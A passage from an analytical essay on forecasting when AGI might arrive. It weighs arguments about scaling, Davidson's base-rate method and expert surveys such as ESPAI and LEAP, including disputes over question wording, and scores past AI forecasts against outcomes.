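The comparison with alchemy is flawed because alchemists never made any gold, whereas neural networks already do much of the work that people want from AGI. In that way they are more like Newcomen's engine, which wasted most of its coal but did pump out the mine. Whether this second comparison is right depends on whether present systems have an early, wasteful form of general intelligence or lack something essential to it.

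### What scaling may leave unsolved

Yarrow Bouchard thinks they lack something essential. Four of the six research problems she lists are not specific to any kind of data or task: continual learning, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. She argues in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little experience, and that having many slowly acquired skills is no substitute.

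Bouchard's main example is again AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system. She assumes, very generously, that a human professional needs 23 years of practice, while AlphaStar played against itself for 60,000 years, more than 2,500 times as long. Some top players have also suggested that its win rate levelled off because they learned how to beat it after meeting it repeatedly. AlphaStar was no longer learning, so it could not adjust to them. Bouchard argues that continued training would not have helped much, because a system that needs thousands of times more experience than its opponents will still fall behind whenever they change their tactics.

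People who expect scaling to work reply that companies can make up for slow learning with more data and computing power. Bouchard objects that the data do not exist for many skills. There are almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions, for instance, and business negotiations usually happen in private. She also cites the philosopher Toby Ord on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its successes. He calculates that scaling this up for language models by as much again as companies already have would take five times the world's annual electricity generation. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032, though they leave open whether AI-generated text could replace it.

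Reliability is a concern because small error rates compound over long jobs. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a mistake in any step ruins the result. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job correctly with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.999% per step, the probability rises to 99.9%. A system can therefore look nearly perfect in a short demonstration and still be useless for long, unsupervised work, unless it can notice and correct its own mistakes.

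The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. About 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) reported the result as apparent support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI.

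The sample was small and mostly academic. AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, of whom 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment. About a fifth were students. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on AI with physical bodies, so the 76% probably describes a self-selected subset of the 475.

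More importantly, the question did not cover dates or theories, so the 76% would include both someone who thinks AGI needs one more clever training method, which an engineer might find by accident next year, and someone who expects to wait a century for a science of the mind. Sarma and colleagues report that LeCun himself said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though he warned that it could take much longer. The survey is reasonable evidence that most of these researchers expected AGI to need new ideas, but not that they thought it had to wait for a theory of intelligence.

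### Evidence from mathematics

By November 2025 there was already at least one good candidate for a correct and novel idea from a language model. That month Bouchard asked why language models, after producing trillions of words, had not come up with a single such idea in any scientific or academic field. She was not sure that making them a million times larger would change this.

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to computer programs and other software tests the results. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. Two months later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored high enough for a gold medal at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by solving five of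 the six problems.

The solution to an open problem, or to a newly written Olympiad problem, is not in a model's training data, so the model cannot copy it. These results count against the claim that language models only repeat or slightly rearrange what they have read, at least in mathematics. They also weaken the premise that a theory has to come first, because companies built systems that find proofs even though nobody has a scientific theory of how mathematicians find them.

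The results provide much less evidence about the rest of the sceptics' list. Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems, and it improved on the best known solution in about 20% of them. The failures did little harm because the testing software discards bad proposals. Hospitals have no such software to test treatment plans. A system that succeeds on one problem in five can be very useful to mathematicians and still be far less reliable than many other jobs require.

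A proof does not show that the system learned anything lasting from finding it, or that it could learn an unfamiliar trade by watching it for a few days. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to training, because its problems have exact statements, it has a large literature, and a computer can check many of the answers.

Researchers designed the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to test generalisation more directly. A system must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, and the puzzles are meant to make memorisation useless. Sarma and colleagues report that in February 2026 one Google model scored roughly 85% and one Anthropic model roughly 70%. They could not tell whether the scores reflected better abstract reasoning or better adaptation to this type of puzzle. They think the most informative evidence will come from systems that cost at least $10 billion to train. The case for scaling becomes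 much stronger if those systems handle unfamiliar tasks, questions of cause and effect, and long problems well, while the case for new ideas becomes much stronger if they remain brittle despite the extra computing power.

The 76% answered before any of these results, and it is unclear what they would say now. "Current approaches" meant the approaches of early 2025. If the systems of 2026 are larger versions of those approaches, the majority's doubts look weaker. If they depend on new ideas, the majority may have been right that scaling alone was not enough, but the new ideas came quickly.

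### A base rate without a theory

Someone with no opinion on any of this can still estimate a probability. Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field of AI. Each year this person learns only how much effort is going into AI research and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson asked what probability of AGI this person should give. Deutsch would presumably reject the exercise because the answer doesn't rest on an explanation of intelligence.

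The simplest method is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. After *n* failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) also explains Davidson's framework as a sequence of trials.

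By the end of 2026, AI research will have had 70 failed years since 1956, so the chance for the next year is 1/72. To find the chance for the next ten years, multiply the chances of failing in each of them:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

The numbers in between cancel out. The chance of at least one success is what remains, 10/81, or about 12%.

Davidson found serious problems with this calculation. In 1956 the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, although ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each trial lasts. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance within ten years rises from 91% to 99%.

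His solution was to choose the first-year chance by looking at other ambitious projects. If that chance is 1/*N*, and the other assumptions stay as they are in Laplace's rule, the chance for the next year after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). Davidson's central estimate for the first year was 1 in 300. After 70 failures, the chance of failing for another ten years is:

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

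That leaves a 10/379 chance of success, or about 2.6%. The history is exactly the same as before, but the answer is less than a quarter of Laplace's. Other starting points give other answers:

| Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance within ten years, as of 1956 | Chance within ten years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1 in 50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
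| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure to build AGI should greatly change the forecast of someone who expected it almost at once, but barely change that of someone who always expected it to take centuries. Davidson concluded that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI in the near future. In this framework, a very low probability of AGI soon has to come mainly from an initial belief that it would be extremely hard to build.

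This formula gives Bouchard's figure of one in a thousand by the end of 2032 only if the first-year chance is about 1 in 7,000. Davidson thought anything below 1 in 3,000 would be difficult to justify. Bouchard does not have to accept the formula, because she relies on evidence about current systems that it ignores. But the long history of failed attempts to build AGI cannot justify her number on its own.

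Davidson's starting point is not very secure either. He based it on four reference classes and called all the resulting arguments fairly weak. The class he considered most relevant was the goals of serious scientific fields, where his conservative reading of the successes gave 1 in 300. The class with the best data was notable mathematical conjectures, which researchers had been resolving at about 1 in 170 per year, but he doubted that solving one was much like building AGI. The formula also assumes that the chance of success never changes, which Davidson admitted is unrealistic. A field that gains researchers or better tools should make faster progress.

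One way to allow for such changes is to count effort instead of years. When Davidson defined each trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total work by AI researchers, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. Counting increases in the computing power behind the largest AI systems raised it to 15%, because he expected computing power to grow fast enough to fit many trials into a few years. He also tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order, as Bouchard's list suggests. These models gave much lower probabilities in the early years, but after a few decades their probabilities were within a factor of two of the simple model's, because they contain no information about how many steps are left.

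Davidson took a weighted average of the different versions, reserved some probability for AGI being impossible, and estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. He chose the weights by intuition and encouraged readers to try their own. The method deliberately leaves out evidence about how close existing systems are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI. Anyone who thinks current systems are close to AGI would expect the omission to make the probabilities too low.

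## What do the surveys say, and how much depends on the wording?

Davidson's method leaves out what researchers know about current AI systems. Surveys collect that knowledge, along with much guesswork. The main surveys give dates from 2040 to 2164 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, and much of that range comes from differences between the questions.

### The main results

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They invited attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of AGI conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied, and the median year they gave for a 50% chance was 2040. Attendees of the AGI conferences, who presumably take AGI more seriously than most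 researchers do, sent 72 of the replies. The median for these attendees was also 2040, while the medians of the other groups were 2048 or 2050. The overall median therefore depends partly on whom Müller and Bostrom invited and who replied.

ESPAI has used much larger samples. Its 2016 and 2022 rounds went to authors from two leading machine learning conferences, and in 2023 Grace and colleagues widened the survey to six publication venues.

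| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Event | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | 21% | HLMI / FAOL | 2061 / 2136 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | 17% | HLMI / FAOL | 2060 / 2164 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | HLMI / FAOL | 2047 / 2116 |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | Standing panel | – | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

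AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024, but Grace's *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. AI Impacts has since published them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The subtitle suggests that the forecast dates moved earlier again, although the respondents answered before seeing any of the systems of 2025 and 2026.

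Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk were less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but within each group, people who find the subject more interesting may still have been more likely to respond. The effect could be large. If respondents give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 on average, and the people who did not reply would have given it 30%, the average for everyone invited would be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 30%, or 33%.

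The results also depend on where respondents studied. In all three rounds from 2016 to 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. In 2016 the Asian group expected it in 30 years and the North American group in 74. A survey with the same questions but a larger share of North American respondents would have produced a later date.

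### From individual answers to one curve

The ESPAI dates in the table come from a curve that combines respondents' forecasts, and possibly no respondent gave any of them. To illustrate the method, suppose the survey asks two respondents for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 50 years.

One of them, a sceptic, answers 10%, 19% and 41%. These answers imply that if HLMI has not arrived by the start of a decade, it has a 10% chance of arriving during that decade. A gamma curve can fit this pattern exactly. It reaches 50% after about 66 years, although the survey did not ask about dates more than 50 years away. The other respondent, an optimist, answers 50%, 75% and 97%, and the matching curve reaches 50% after 10 years.

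AI Impacts averages such curves year by year. For these two respondents, the average is 30% after 10 years, 47% after 20 and 69% after 50, and it reaches 50% after about 22 years. The midpoint between their own 50% dates is 38 years. The averaged curve's 50% date is much closer to the optimist's because the optimist's curve rises steeply at the start, while the sceptic's is still low.

The fitted shape matters most for distant dates. The FAOL date of 2116 was 93 years away when respondents answered, but those who were asked about fixed years usually gave no probability beyond 50 years ahead. If the last probability they gave was still below 50%, the rest of their curve is an extrapolation.

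The average curve from 2023 has a narrower confidence interval than the one from 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn that this is because more people responded, not because their views converged. *2022 AI expert survey results* shows the individual curves behind the 2022 average. Almost every combination of year and probability had at least one respondent who more or less endorsed it.

### Tasks and occupations

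The 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL were about seventy years apart in 2023, and more than sixty years apart in every round from 2016 to 2023. The 10% dates were only ten years apart in 2023, when the combined forecast put them at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, discussed the 2023 results under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". A reader replied that different people had answered the two questions, so the gap does not show individuals contradicting themselves. ESPAI gives each respondent a random selection of topics, and 1,714 people answered the HLMI question in 2023 while 774 answered the FAOL question. Groups of that size are unlikely to differ by seventy years by chance, and even less likely to do so in the same direction three times, so the questions must account for most of the gap.

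Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, but they point out other differences between the questions besides the words "task" and "occupation", including that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Respondents who dated FAOL could therefore allow for wars, economic collapse or a ban on AI.

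This could explain the whole gap only if respondents gave such a disruption a high probability. Suppose someone believes that, without a disruption, machines have an 80% chance of reaching this level by 2116. To lower that to 50%, they would have to see a 37.5% chance of a disruption severe enough to stop machines from reaching it by then, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Some respondents may have been that pessimistic, but a disruption that set research back by only ten or twenty years would not be enough.

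The two questions also differed in what came before them. Respondents who dated FAOL had first dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then of an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just answered 2120 for judges, for example, can hardly answer 2050 for all occupations. The HLMI question gave no such prompt, so respondents may have thought of typical tasks and overlooked the hardest.

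This explanation fits a large gap better than the disruption clause does, but it doesn't show which date is more believable. "Every task" includes the hardest task, so the prompt may have corrected an oversight. It may also have made people think about trust, licences and customers' preferences, which they had been asked to ignore.

Grace and colleagues also made a third estimate without asking respondents for a date. Respondents said how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it. An area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years would, at the same pace, need another twenty to cover the rest. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL.

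That is only weak support for the earlier date. The projection is for a typical research area, whereas the dates for HLMI and FAOL both depend on the slowest area. On the other hand, the projection assumes constant progress, and 60% of respondents said their area had moved faster in the second half of their time in it, against 17% who said the first half. A better test would use the same assumptions for the HLMI and FAOL questions, and ask only some respondents to think about the last occupation beforehand.

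### Asking for a year or for a probability

Forecasts for the same event change with how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040, 17 years away. Those who were given years and asked for probabilities did not reach 50% until 2057, 34 years away. Earlier rounds showed a difference in the same direction.

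A form with blanks for the years when the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90% implies that it will eventually reach 90%. If the blanks are instead for the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years, a sceptic can write 1%, 3% and 10%. This may partly explain the difference in answers, though it would not show which form better reflects what people believe. Published ESPAI dates combine answers from both forms.

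The form of the question matters when comparing surveys over time. Müller and Bostrom supplied the probabilities and asked for years, which produced a date of 2040. That date is best compared with the one ESPAI respondents gave on the same kind of form in 2023, which was also 2040. The date did not move in ten years, but ESPAI's standard is much higher, since HLMI covers every task and not just most professions. Researchers in 2023 therefore expected a harder achievement by the same year, although the two surveys also sampled different people and combined the answers differently.

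ESPAI's forecasts do not fit the older criticism that AGI always seems to be about twenty years away. The survey's 50% date for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The expected year barely changed for six years and then moved 13 years earlier in one. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala that does show the pattern. It found, in a limited dataset, that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked.

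A change of wording cannot explain that jump, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to the previous year's. The wider sample is not a good explanation either, since Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues held similar views to the rest. They also found a statistically significant change when they compared only respondents who had answered in years. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast.

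Forecasts for specific achievements moved much less than the forecast for HLMI. ESPAI asked about 32 of the same tasks in both years, such as folding laundry and writing a song that people could not tell from a real artist's. Their expected dates moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Of the 18 tasks that also had forecasts from 2016, 15 had moved later since then. Respondents expected most of the tasks within ten years, so those dates had less room to move than the date for HLMI. The survey took place in the year after ChatGPT's launch, and the jump in the HLMI forecast may partly reflect a general change of mood.

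### LEAP's 80% and 2050

In LEAP's spring 2026 round (20 April to 11 May), the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median arrival year was 2050. Together, the two answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 0.8). That is halfway between the conditional forecast's 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. If the probability is spread evenly over those years, the overall median falls in 2057 or 2058.

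This is only an approximation, because it treats the median expert as one person. The median answer to each question may come from a different panellist, and multiplying two medians does not usually give the median of the products. Suppose that the panel had three experts:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
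| A | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying the medians would give 40%, but the median overall chance is 30%. If the answers in the middle column had been 20% for A, 90% for B and 50% for C, the median for each question would be unchanged, but the median overall chance would be 50%. Multiplying each expert's two answers first and then taking the median gives the accurate figure.

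The superforecasters on the panel also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047. In its question, the Forecasting Research Institute set the standard at the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote in its summary describes AGI as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks and omits the limit on cost. The panel's 2050 date is not a forecast for that more demanding version.

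### The dispute over a 23% chance

The meaning of an earlier LEAP result changed between the questionnaire and the summary. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first report, included a question about three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, finishes years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the "slow" scenario a 28% chance.

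The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI, not how likely each scenario was. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a post published in November 2025 and expanded over the following weeks, Yarrow Bouchard criticised both the question and the way the institute had reported it.

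Bouchard originally complained that even the slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. She considered this AGI or nearly AGI. She worried that respondents would treat it as the least that could happen, which psychologists call anchoring. She wanted a scenario in which AI more or less stagnates.

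One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to pick the best match, so anyone who expected stagnation could choose "slow", and that adding scenarios would have made a long survey longer and the answers worse. The author also said that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Sceptics could therefore answer the question, but the slow category contains both people who expect little to change and people who expect useful household robots. The reply also doesn't rule out anchoring. Bouchard pointed out that measuring it would require at least two versions of the question.

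To show how large such effects can be, she cited a 2023 survey in which the institute had asked about human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. The report author regarded this as a problem specific to measuring very small probabilities. Her reply is reasonable, because few people have a feel for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, and the scenario question involved much larger numbers. The extinction survey is good evidence that wording can change answers enormously, but not that it had such a large effect on the scenario question.

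Bouchard also objected that the summary no longer included the phrase "best match". A scenario can be the closest of three without coming true. The report author quickly agreed and promised to restore the phrase.

The most serious objection was that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A candidate predicted to win 55% of the vote may have an 80% or 90% chance of winning. Bouchard also gave the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. A sensible person would answer close to 0% or close to 100%, because the experts will all know whether it has. Neither answer shows how likely the person thinks an eruption is.

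The report author defended the method, which researchers call intersubjective resolution. Nobody can settle objectively whether progress up to 2030 was "rapid", so the institute planned to compare each forecast with the panel's later opinion, which would let it reward people for accuracy.

A forum writer called titotal took up Bouchard's argument and worked out how far the answers could differ from the beliefs behind them. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. The expert also thinks that the panel will probably judge this correctly, but not certainly. If progress is rapid, there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. If it is not, there is still a 20% chance. The expert's probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is:

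0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%

An expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should therefore answer 36%. But the survey asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid", not how likely it was to be their most common choice. Suppose 90% of panellists will say "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% will say so if it is not. The best answer then depends on how the organisers score it. If they square the error, the expert should give the probability-weighted average of the two results, which is again 36%. If they use the size of the error without squaring it, the expert should answer 20%, the result in the more likely case. The institute squares the error, but few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey.

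On these assumptions, someone whose answer matched the published figure of 23% would believe rapid progress had only about a 4% chance, since 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.2 is roughly 0.23. If the panel would be wrong only 10% of the time in either direction, that person would believe the chance was about 16%. If respondents ignored the wording and gave their own probability, that probability would be 23%. At least one respondent, an experienced superforecaster, later admitted misreading the question.

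By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to the state of AI. Ezra Karger, an economist at the institute, still defended asking about the panel, arguing that someone stubborn might call progress rapid whatever happened, and that asking that person to predict other people's opinions separates their own view from the group's likely verdict. Karger also said that the error had little effect on the report, whose five main findings were each supported by several pieces of evidence.

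titotal agreed that the mistake did not invalidate the rest of the survey, which had 18 questions. But this was one of only a few about AI progress in general, and its result was easy to quote. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), in a blog post that December, still reported it as a 23% chance. The correction makes the report's description accurate, but it cannot recover what respondents thought they were answering. titotal suggested asking people directly for the probability of each scenario, and then asking separately how they expect the panel to vote. The second answer can be scored, and the first shows what they believe.

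The 2026 question about AGI has a milder form of the same problem because it also relies on the panel's verdict. The 80% is a probability, but 2050 is a forecast of when the panel will agree, which may be some time after a qualifying system goes on sale.

### What survives a change of wording

The surveys don't support a single arrival year for AGI, but they do support a few weaker conclusions. The firmest is that researchers disagree widely even when the question is concrete. LEAP asked what share of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 will come from drugs that AI discovered. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the top quarter of experts forecast 50% and the bottom quarter 10%. That question doesn't depend on a definition of general intelligence, so the disagreement over AGI is unlikely to be only about definitions.

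On all the main questions, the group forecasts give human-level AI more than a negligible chance of arriving in the next few decades, though some respondents gave far lower chances. FAOL, which gives the latest dates, still had a 10% chance by 2037 in the 2023 survey. LEAP's figures imply about a 20% chance by 2039 for a less demanding event. None of the group forecasts makes AGI close to certain either, since LEAP's figures leave about a 40% chance that the panel will not have agreed by 2065.

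The shift towards earlier dates is also fairly robust. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier, so the direction of change was the same under both wordings. LEAP adds evidence from people who answered the same question twice, in mid-2025 and in spring 2026. It asked how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

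Among panellists who took part both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Neither new wording nor new respondents can explain these increases. But most people changed their forecasts little. About 15% of participants raised theirs by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by as much. Because the question concerned the size of AI's effects, people could also raise their forecasts without changing when they expected AGI to arrive.

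Agreement between different methods is stronger evidence when their errors are independent, which is often not true of recent forecasts of AI progress. In autumn 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. In response, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. Until then even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists others who revised their timelines after the same report, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

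If METR's estimate is too high, all of these forecasters may be wrong for the same reason. METR itself would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Surveys have the same weakness to a lesser degree, because thousands of researchers see the same product launches and graphs, and many have read earlier surveys. It is reasonable to change a forecast in response to important news, but ten people who move their dates after reading one report have not supplied ten independent pieces of evidence. The strength of the case still depends on how accurate METR's measurements are.

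## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been so far?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AGI will arrive unless the predicted date has passed, but many narrower forecasts about AI can already be checked. Early predictors of human-level AI often expected it too soon. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve, but they have been roughly right about how little the wider economy would change.

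### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer could fool about 30% of its questioners into thinking it was a person. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. If the predictor gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if the predictor named a year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving, he used that year.

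Predictions often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Of these, 21 expert predictions and 13 non-expert predictions put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of knowing more about the date than anyone else.

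Armstrong and Sotala had expected this from psychological research, which shows that experts judge best when a task repeats and they soon find out whether they were right. People who predict AGI get no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for a more cynical theory, that researchers predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

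The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published dataset never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date, and had counted the 62 entries marked "expert authority" as experts. That label seems to have covered both experts who relied only on their intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had said. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were each counted in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had erred.

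AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the blog version of the correction, includes Armstrong's new breakdown of the predictions:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The difference doesn't show that any group knew more than the others, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. AGI researchers would therefore tend to give early dates even if their work had taught them nothing about the timing.

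When predictions are spread over a century, many of them must be badly wrong, but AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that the distribution as a whole may still be informative. The failed predictions show that many people expected AGI too soon, but not that people generally do. Because AGI has not arrived, only predictions that were too early can be counted as errors so far. Someone who predicted 2090 may turn out to be decades too late, but we can't know that yet.

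### Two surveys, the same 32 milestones

Forecasts of milestones short of AGI are easier to check, because some of those milestones have happened. In 2016 ESPAI asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. The blogger Scott Alexander checked their answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He judged that they had dated six milestones too early and six too late, and that they were badly wrong only about the video game Angry Birds, which they had been 90% sure AI would have mastered by then. He scored their date for the history essay, 2023, as exactly right.

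The 2022 ESPAI repeated the same questions with a mostly new group of researchers, whose forecasts were much less accurate. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of the milestones by 2023, each before the median forecast date. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening that early.

Three of the nine had happened before the survey began. A program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at poker in 2019, but the 2022 respondents did not expect AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. They also expected AI to become able to write simple sorting programs in 2025, though it had been able to since 2021.

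Respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about something AI could already do, and so imagined a harder task. Alexander checked this explanation against five milestones that AI had not reached at the time of the survey, but that ChatGPT reached three months after it closed. Respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years. They were also poor at predicting which milestones would come first. The correlation between the tasks they expected soonest and the tasks AI managed was only 0.1 to 0.2.

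Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable rather than a specific date. In both surveys, respondents put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten, and hard ones about fifty. If this habit fully explained their answers, every predicted date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, but the median shift was three years. The habit didn't make the 2016 forecasts less accurate, because the medium-sounding tasks were five to ten years away, but by 2022 some of them were months away or already done.

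The count of nine early milestones and none late exaggerates how much the 2022 forecasts underestimated AI progress. The earliest median date in that survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by 2023. Better evidence comes from the milestones that arrived before the date by which forecasters gave them a 10% chance of arriving. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about three of the 29 milestones not yet reached in 2022 would ever arrive that early, but at least five did so within about a year. Most of those five came from a single product, so they are closer to one large surprise than to five independent ones.

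### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

The XPT also took place in 2022, before ChatGPT, and its 169 participants spent more effort on their forecasts than survey respondents do. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by 2025. Four of them concerned AI systems' results on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

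| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95, and the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a score of about 0.84. Both are close to 1, the worst possible score.

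Multiplying the four probabilities gives all four outcomes together a chance of about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' views, and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'. This calculation assumes that the questions were independent, but better language models raised all the scores at once. Someone who underestimated language models in 2022 was bound to be wrong on several of these questions, so the four errors are weaker evidence of poor judgement than four unrelated errors would be.

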